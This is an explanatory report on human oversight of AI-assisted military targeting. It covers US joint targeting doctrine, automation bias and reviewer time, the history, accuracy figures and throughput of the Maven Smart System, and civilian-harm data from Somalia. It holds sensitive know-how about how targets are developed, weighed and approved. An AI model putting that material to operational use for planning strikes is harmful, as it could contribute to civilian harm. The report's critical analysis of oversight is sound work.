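# Human oversight of AI-assisted military targeting

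## How targets are chosen and where people decide

AI-assisted military targeting is the use of machine-learning software to help armed forces choose what to attack and how. The software can label vehicles in drone video, search intelligence files, rank possible targets and suggest weapons for them. A person generally still makes the formal decision to attack. Human oversight consists of the checks this person makes before deciding, and the testing, legal advice and outside investigation that can catch what they miss. The subject gained attention with reports from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It also includes the Maven Smart System, the main AI-enabled software that US forces use for intelligence and targeting.

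Armed forces publish little about how they use AI in targeting, but their ordinary procedure for choosing targets is far better documented. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is hard to establish what part AI played in a particular use of force without privileged access. The US manual on targeting for operations involving more than one service is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that allows a greater role for AI in designating targets. Only the 2018 edition is public, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a commentary on the same report by the software firm SoftwareSeni. That edition remains the best available baseline, though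 current practice may already differ from it.

### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the process a military repeats to set aims, develop targets, choose weapons, approve strikes, carry them out and assess the results. US doctrine divides it into six phases, and staffs often work on several at once. To see how the work is divided, suppose the enemy army has begun storing rocket motors in a farm co-operative's warehouse at the edge of a town, eighty metres from a clinic.

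In phase 1, the commander of the joint force sets the aims, in this case to reduce rocket fire on a port. The commander also issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, how staff should identify them and who may validate them. Nobody has mentioned the warehouse yet, but the decision to put rockets first already makes a strike on it more likely. AI is little used at this stage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) think that using AI to set operational aims is still more an aspiration than a practice, although war games that use AI may shape those aims indirectly.

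Phase 2 is target development. An intelligence analyst studies the enemy's rocket force as a system of factories, stores, launchers, roads and crews, and works out which parts' loss would weaken it most. The warehouse appears to be one of them. The analyst opens an electronic folder for it, under a unique identification number, and fills it with imagery, reports and a description of what the building is used for. The folder draws on the target database, the official record of sites and their military function, which planners use to build strike plans. In the 2018 procedure, the same database holds the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. If the clinic opened last year and nobody has added it to the database, planners who rely on the database will not know it is there.

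The analyst's proposal that commanders approve the warehouse for attack is a target nomination. Software can produce nominations too. Computer vision, AI that detects and labels objects in images or video, might pick out military trucks in the yard. A large language model, trained on text and able to answer questions and summarise documents, might condense two hundred reports that mention the site, and a ranking program might place the warehouse above forty other candidates. Blanchard and Bruun also describe a technique that marks individuals as possible targets because data on their daily habits resemble data on existing suspects. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from Israel's reported practice that such software is now used to identify, select and nominate targets, and that it can constrain people's role in decisions with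 legal weight or even exclude them.

Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by giving a second opinion on what the building is for. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would overstretch the agencies. The agencies' opinion does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body confirms that the warehouse fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's orders on when its forces may fight. A military lawyer advises, and under the manual one should be immediately available at every level of command.

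The lawyer works mainly from three rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A warehouse, for example, is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to limit harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is not lawful. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to weigh them case by case.

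A building's legal status can change with its use. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a school, which becomes a military objective if troops take up position in it and may stop being one when they leave. The lawyer's answer about the warehouse therefore depends on how recent the analyst's evidence is. Lawyers still dispute how far a commander may rely on software when applying these rules.

In phase 3, a weapons planner works out what it would take to destroy the rocket motors. Computer models use the building's size, shape and hardness, along with the weapon's release height and angle of fall, to predict the damage. Trained staff also estimate the harm to people and property nearby. The planner may find that a large bomb would bring down the clinic's walls, and propose dropping a smaller one at night, when the clinic is shut. Under the US manual, the decision to strike cannot rest on casualty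 estimates alone, and if the expected harm exceeds a command's threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Automated matching of weapons to targets is old, but Blanchard and Bruun cite newer tools, including a chatbot that a US start-up advertised as an aid to choosing munitions. They also mention proposals to map critical infrastructure with AI, which might improve estimates of civilian harm.

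The commander decides in phase 4, usually on a list of targets rather than a single one. Staff combine the nominated targets into one list in order of priority, match them to the available aircraft and munitions, and brief the commander, who approves, rejects or changes the list. Staff also condense each target folder into a summary, so the commander may see the warehouse as one line among many, with a weapon and an estimate of civilian harm beside it. AI can indicate which weapons are available and suitable, and it can influence the order in which the commander sees the targets.

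Phase 5 covers detailed planning by the unit that will carry out the strike, and then the strike itself. Staff check that striking the target still serves the commander's aims and that its location is correct. The crew must positively identify the target before they attack. If they see stretchers in the warehouse yard, they should hold off and report, because the new facts may have made the attack unlawful. AI can help to track a target and update its position.

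After the strike, in phase 6, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, whether the building still works as a store and what else the blast damaged. They may recommend a second attack. AI can support this work, for instance by comparing images from before and after the strike. The results go back into the databases, so a wrong assessment can put the same building through the targeting cycle again.

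### Planned strikes and strikes against the clock

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target in advance and plan action against it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become reachable too late for that process, typically within the current 24-hour period. Suppose a drone operator sees a lorry with a rocket launcher leave the yard. Staff now have to find the lorry, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, engage it and assess the result, perhaps before it reaches a tunnel.

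The same general standards of intelligence apply to the lorry as to the warehouse, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may have less detailed knowledge of the lorry when they attack. Legal and operational checks still come before the order to fire, though the manual allows much shorter coordination and approval when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon. Commanders can prepare by deciding in advance who may approve what and how much risk to civilians they will accept. Planned targets also go through the final steps of the dynamic process, where the crew mainly confirms earlier decisions.

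Much of AI's military appeal is that it saves time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI reduces work that took hours or days to seconds (cited in *Beyond Targeting*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). Even if both claims are true, they don't settle how the time saved is used. Staff could use it to take a second look at a site such as a clinic, or to pursue more targets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a faster tempo can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, before anyone has noticed that they are there.

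### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, rankings or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It acts only in phase 5, whereas decision support can be used in every phase. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher will attack the lorry unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

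Decision support is much older than the current wave of AI. Traditional programs follow fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and return the same answer for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" reluctantly because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role, while in some reported cases the software appears to have weakened that role.

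Officials and scholars describe a person's role in an attack in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. US policy uses the terms a little more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so one human choice can cover several engagements. When a weapon selects and engages targets on its own, the human is "out of the loop". US policy does not prohibit such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term.

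Whether a system is semi-autonomous or fully autonomous depends partly on its settings. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the same hardware engages it without the operator. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) describes weapons that could run fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Such weapons could quickly become fully autonomous if the policy changed.

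Habit can also turn decision support into what Blanchard and Bruun describe as a de facto autonomous weapon. If an operator approves every recommendation within seconds, the software is in effect selecting the targets, even if it is officially only advisory. The reported new US doctrine may be close to the line between decision support and an autonomous weapon. SoftwareSeni describes a commander who no longer approves each engagement in advance but supervises AI-generated recommendations and can veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so. That would make the commander a human on the loop. But this account is a second-hand reading of an unreleased text, and until the Pentagon publishes it, nobody outside can say how far the change goes.

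### What a reviewer needs

Oversight of targeting has three layers: review of individual targets, institutional checks on the people and systems that produce targets, and scrutiny from outside the armed forces. Public statements about a "human in the loop" concern the first layer and often give no information about its quality. Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that a person's presence does not guarantee judgement suited to the context.

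One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A lawyer who sees "military storage, 94 per cent" beside the warehouse may read the co-operative's delivery records less carefully than a colleague who never saw the figure. People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss sound output because a machine produced it. Researchers have run experiments on how strong these tendencies are. A review is real only if it could change the outcome for good reasons, and for that the reviewer needs at least time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse.

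A reviewer needs time to open the target's folder, look at the imagery and ask when the analyst last confirmed the building's use. Both the minutes available per target and the number of targets per shift matter, since a reviewer with ten minutes for one warehouse can check it more thoroughly than a reviewer with ten minutes for sixty.

Independent information means evidence from outside the system under review. An imagined scene published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, shows how hard it is to review a recommendation without it. An officer receives a recommendation at 2.47 in the morning. An allied partner supplied the model, and the partner's intelligence cell spent sixteen hours building the target's pattern of life. The officer has met none of these people. The officer can usefully check that the recommendation is complete and consistent, but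 can hardly tell whether it is true. A reviewer assessing the warehouse has the same problem if their only map of the area is the one that omits the clinic.

Staff need to understand both targeting and the software they use. The US military's Joint Targeting School (2026) prepares staff for operational-level targeting duties in ten training days, which cannot leave much time to learn how a particular model tends to fail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned about relying on automation well before language models arrived. In their manual, they treat automation as decision-support technology and encourage commanders to automate steps where they can, but tell them to resist the temptation to rely on it for targeting expertise. In their example, a user who takes weather data straight from a machine may not know the data's weaknesses, or that it has expired, and may base a risky decision on it.

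Authority to refuse is harder to observe from outside. The lawyer advises and the intelligence agencies comment, but the commander decides, so it is clear who is responsible. However, most of the people who might notice the clinic can only object, and how much their objections count depends on the commander and the culture of the headquarters. A reviewer who must justify every refusal but never an approval has less authority in practice than on the organisation chart.

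### Checks by institutions and by outsiders

A reviewer with all four advantages still cannot test a computer-vision model or audit a database during a shift. The institution is responsible for that work, which includes testing the software before and after deployment, reviewing its legality, keeping target records and no-strike lists current, and employing staff who study civilian harm and advise planners on how to avoid it. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports on a Pentagon manual in which the military acknowledges that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have negative strategic consequences for the United States and its allies.

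These checks are firmer for weapons than for decision support. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service explains, it requires realistic testing, new tests when a system's operating state changes, adequate training and, for the weapons it covers, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only places the warehouse at the top of a list can fall outside the directive, even if commanders strike whatever is at the top.

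International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states bound by it to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Whether this duty covers decision-support software is unsettled. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does when the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. The Red Cross view seems more sensible, because so much of target selection now happens before any weapon is involved.

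Legislatures, courts and the press provide outside scrutiny. The US Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice when officials waive the directive's requirements. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further and make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

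*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box", in which government secrecy surrounds AI that is itself opaque. A journalist or judge who wanted to know why the warehouse came first on the list would need access to the classified target folder, and even then the analyst who used the model may be unable to explain its ranking.

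## Maven Smart System: how the US military finds and assigns targets with AI

Palantir, a US data company, builds Maven Smart System. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as space) had licences for it, according to CSET. The public record on Maven is one of the fullest for any AI-enabled targeting software. It consists mostly of exercises, officials' speeches, product demonstrations and the work of one reporter, Katrina Manson, and very little of it describes how reviewers handled a particular strike.

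### The programme and the platform

Maven Smart System is one product of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved a team to bring AI into military operations. The team started with drone video. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than their analysts could watch, and nobody reviewed some of the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

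Marine colonel Drew Cukor ran the project until late 2021. Before Work approved it, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which was enough to impress Work, Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. Officials publicly presented Maven as a way to sort footage, but Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects.

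The team had algorithms in the field by the end of 2017, starting with Somalia, Iraq and Syria, but they worked badly. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each video frame separately, so a label would flicker on and off as the model found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Operators in Somalia found this distracting and soon disconnected the software. They started using it again after a specialist worked beside them to adjust the display and an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even then, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

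Google supplied some of the early algorithms, and Cukor hoped it would also build the display, a kind of Google Earth for war. When Google's employees discovered the contract in 2018, they protested, and the company decided not to renew it. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

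Cukor had meanwhile taken his idea for the display to Palantir. Several organisations, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, built prototypes, and Palantir's became Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he disputes.

The programme later split. In January 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over the computer-vision work, now called NGA Maven. Its models send detections to Maven Smart System and other tools. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Maven Smart System's licences. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform to move to that office and set the platform on course to become a programme of record.

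Confusing NGA Maven with Maven Smart System can distort user counts. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as the NGA's director, said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 tools. CSIS treats 20,000 as the number of Maven Smart System users and applies Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months to estimate roughly 80,000 users today. If Whitworth was counting NGA Maven users, as he said, some of them never used Maven Smart System, and the estimate of 80,000 is too high.

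### One detection, step by step

The Pentagon and Palantir have both demonstrated how the platform would handle a target like the lorry in the earlier example, which leaves the warehouse yard with a rocket launcher. These demonstrations show what the software can do, but a headquarters at war may use it differently.

The process starts with data feeds, including drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Analysts used to consult separate systems for this data, and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. The platform puts it all on a single map, where an officer might see the drone's view of the lorry beside a radio signal from the same road.

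A computer-vision model then looks for objects in the video. Its developers trained it on many images in which people had marked and named each object, adjusting it until its labels largely matched the ones people had given. When the model finds a similar pattern in the live video, a labelled yellow box appears around the lorry. Such models can also produce a confidence score, which reflects how strongly the image matches what the model has learned. A score of 90 per cent means that the label has a 90 per cent chance of being right only if testers have confirmed that the two agree. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson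 blamed the training data.

Next, an analyst accepts or rejects the label. CSIS calls this human validation, but it involves much less than a board's validation of a target. An analyst who confirms that the yellow box contains a launcher has not established who owns it, whether it works or who lives beside the road. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That speed may do little harm when an analyst is counting tanks in a depot, but it is far more dangerous if nobody checks more closely before the labeled object becomes a target.

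The user can then move the accepted detection into a targeting workflow. Truthdig's critical essay *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrating this step in March 2026: "left click, right click, left click". The lorry is now a target nomination. The software suggests and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For example, the user might have to choose between a drone four minutes away with little fuel and a jet eleven minutes away with plenty. None of these measures covers harm to civilians, so staff still need the separate estimate that doctrine requires.

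A request to strike passes up the chain of command for approval, and the user can send the order from the same screen. Analysts then use drones or satellites to assess the damage, and store their assessment in the system. Palantir has also added a language model that lets users ask questions about this material in plain English. Stanley said the whole process used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

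People now do fewer of the tasks in this process. Manson told Hendrix that, in 2023 and 2024, the people building the platform described to her a decision cycle that had involved a person at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person's role was becoming supervisory. A commander still made the final decision to strike. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated". Calling Maven a weapons system is hard to reconcile with the usual description of it as decision support, and the difference matters because US rules impose their strictest tests on weapons.

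### How often the labels are right

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone repeated these figures in the present tense in March 2026, but developers have had at least two years to retrain the models since the data was collected, so the figures are a poor guide to Maven's performance in Iran.

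These figures are still useful for working out what a human check can achieve. Suppose the machine labels 1,000 objects and gets 600 right. An analyst then judges each label independently and is right 84 per cent of the time. The analyst would approve 504 of the correct labels and 64 of the wrong ones, so about 11 per cent of the approved labels would be wrong. If the machine got only 300 right, as in bad weather, about 31 per cent of the approved labels would be wrong. Both results are optimistic because they assume that the analyst is as accurate in cloud as in sunshine and is never influenced by the machine's label.

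Newer official claims are more favourable and much less precise. NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements improving its models' accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It gives no percentage, test conditions or breakdown by type of object. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth gave several statistics, including an 80 per cent fall in the delay in running the models over a year, but no accuracy rate. He also announced that the agency had accredited two models, one of them used by NGA Maven, under a new scheme of standards.

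A single accuracy rate would be of limited use anyway, because it wouldn't distinguish between missing a launcher that is there and detecting one that isn't. The second mistake is more dangerous for people nearby. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day, and at one million, a 1% error rate would leave analysts with 10,000 false labels a day. Most would never come near a strike list, but a person or a system has to remove the ones that do.

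Test results also go out of date as conditions change. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. US staff gathered new images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. In exercises run by the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army's rapid-deployment headquarters, soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). This is among the better evidence that human oversight of Maven can work, because these users knew the tool well enough to recognize when not to trust it and had the authority to act. But they also had engineers with them and were not under enemy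 fire.

*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that current evaluations of AI for targeting test the model without the person who uses it, so they show little about how people and software behave together under time pressure and inside a military hierarchy. For Maven, a more informative figure would be the share of wrong labels that tired analysts in a working headquarters fail to catch, but no such figure is public.

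### Twenty people and two thousand

Claims about Maven's productivity are bolder than claims about its accuracy. The most famous comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with Palantir and other companies. Each exercise practised every step from finding a target to firing at it, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. The first test of the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but the developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people eventually matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

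Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They wanted to explain how the Army and its contractors had built the system, and deliberately left out operational details. The report therefore doesn't define "performance" or give a number of targets, error rate or estimate of civilian harm for either cell. The Iraq cell worked in a war with the computers of 2003, while the exercise cell fired at practice targets. A large gain in staff efficiency is plausible, because much of the old work was moving data between systems. But the comparison can't show that 20 people checked their targets as well as 2,000 did.

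Later sources repeat what appears to be the same finding with different dates, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. CSET, which published Probasco's report, now dates the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Whitworth said that the corps had "recently" matched and even exceeded the old benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2025).

C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps could pass a target digitally in under one minute. Whitworth said that one unit had cut the time between sensing and engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise. Both figures cover only the time until the data or the weapon arrives, so neither measures how long anyone spent questioning the target.

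The evidence for a tenfold gain is weaker. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity, and the official offered no data or date for the starting point. The number of targets a country can hit also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and prepared target folders it has.

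The Iran war appeared to confirm the first part of the claim. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the 24 hours after the campaign began on 28 February 2026, and Central Command has said its staff used AI tools. Manson herself cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". According to Livingstone, The Washington Post reported that Maven had generated hundreds of strike coordinates on that first day, which suggests that many of the other targets came from elsewhere.

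The pace also fell. By Manson's count, about 6,000 targets had been struck within ten days, or about 550 a day after the first day. The White House later reported more than 13,000 over the first 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), so the last four weeks averaged about 250 a day. None of these totals implies a rate near 5,000 a day. One likely reason for the decline is that staff had prepared many of the opening targets before the war, although shortages of munitions or of worthwhile targets could also explain it.

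### How much time a reviewer could have

A total of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but a headquarters can review many targets at once, so each can get more time than that. If 20 people reviewed targets in parallel for the full 24 hours without a break, they would work 480 hours in total, or about 29 minutes of one person's time per target. The figure of 20 is an assumption taken from the exercises. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets for Iran, and the real number may well have been much higher.

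The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 20 people work in two shifts, only ten are on duty at a time and each target gets about 14 minutes. If an intelligence analyst, a weapons planner and a lawyer must each look at every target within that time, each has under five minutes. A staff of 2,000 working round the clock could give every target 48 hours of labour.

Faster paces leave much less, even with 20 tireless reviewers:

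| Pace | One target every | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day, as in Iran's first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day, the capacity an official described to Manson | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, a goal of Army leaders | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The hourly goal includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, and the firing units it covers would share the work. Some dismissals take a second, but 72 seconds is hardly enough time to open and read a target folder.

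An average of 29 minutes per target can be misleading, because reviewers may have spent weeks studying the targets prepared before the war. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 were ready in advance. The 20 reviewers could spend ten minutes confirming that nothing had changed at each of these and still have 104 minutes for each of the 200 new ones. The average would then understate the review of both groups, since the old targets would have had far more attention in total and the new ones would get more on the day.

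The ten-minute confirmation is the weak point, because a reviewer who consults only the folder will not notice that a building's use has changed. This risk is more than hypothetical, since sources briefed on preliminary findings linked the strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the war, to outdated intelligence. For prepared targets, the date of the last independent check matters more than the minutes spent on review that day, though those minutes matter a great deal when the target is a moving lorry.

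### Better evidence or less checking

Supporters of Maven have a serious argument that the older process was worse. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" for lack of analysts. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Computer vision has helped NGA's analysts sort 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Some of the images that previously went unreviewed presumably showed civilians.

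Cukor makes the same argument about working hours. He said in March 2026 that before these tools, staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His percentages are surely an impression, and he is defending his own project. But if they are roughly right, an analyst on a ten-hour shift had about 18 minutes for analysis, and software that only halved the collection time would raise that to about five hours.

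Moving data by hand also causes errors. In Afghanistan in 2001, the battery died in a device US forces were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans using it. A platform that carries coordinates from one step to the next without retyping can prevent some such mistakes. It can also record who saw what and when, which supporters told Manson could make it easier to hold commanders to account. That depends on investigators getting access to the record.

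Critics reply that operators may not use the time saved to think. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes in its *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* how militaries link several algorithms, so the flaws of one feed into the next. She also describes how people tend to accept the result without corroborating it. If five steps, for example, are each right 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. A person at the end can correct the errors only by going back to the evidence. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that approval may become "a mere formality".

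Bringing everything onto one screen removes some chances to catch errors. The old transfers between eight or nine systems were slow, but each gave someone a chance to notice that a location looked wrong. When the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all work from the same map, an error in it reaches all of them at once. More feeds help only if they are independent. Three reports that derive from the same old database entry are a single source, even if they appear as separate icons.

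CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The evidence that it speeds up decisions is much stronger than the evidence that it preserves rigor and judgment. Maven very probably cuts the time staff spend gathering data, but no public study has measured whether they use the hours saved to check targets or to process more of them. Army leaders' announced goals are for the number of decisions per hour, which suggests the time will go to processing more targets. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how long each review lasts, how many independent sources support each target and how often reviewers reject a target. Manson has called on the military to disclose the first two.

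Analysts may also do less checking of the yellow boxes. Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If commanders act on such reports directly, the first person to check a label could be the one deciding whether to attack.

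## Early AI-assisted strikes in Iraq, Syria and Somalia and the record of civilian harm

Supporters of Maven say that better detection makes strikes more precise and so spares civilians. US forces brought the project's computer vision to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, so the claim can now be tested against several years of strikes.

Supporters point to particular mistakes that AI might prevent. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents to classify how strikes hurt civilians. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces there, an error that software could plausibly catch. According to Kraus, one Maven team member argued that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Maven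 played no part in that strike, so this is a guess. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". The 2022 study does specify how for some errors, but it does not establish whether any fielded system has prevented them.

### What Airwars counted in Somalia

On 18 November 2026 Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relies on Manson's book to place that arrival in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. By then the United States had spent more than a decade fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, with raids and drone strikes.

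Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have been well suited to the country. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not "ruffle so many feathers". Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

Airwars compared the strikes it attributes to US forces in the two years before that December with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports Airwars's figures. The third row of the table is derived from the first two.

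| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than the headline suggests. Shabibi also names other causes and concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

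### Other explanations for the rise

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

Those 19 are weak evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large between the two rates roughly a quarter of the time.

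The article gives a good explanation for the rise in strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. The Intercept (2025) had earlier reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the rules, and that counts of civilian casualties also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

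The change of rules is much more likely than Maven to be the main cause of the increase in strikes. US strikes in Somalia were already rising steeply in 2017, and Maven arrived only in December of that year. Some of the 153 strikes also probably took place while operators had Maven disconnected. However, Shabibi points out that Maven's backers wanted more strikes, since they hoped to find more targets and hit them faster.

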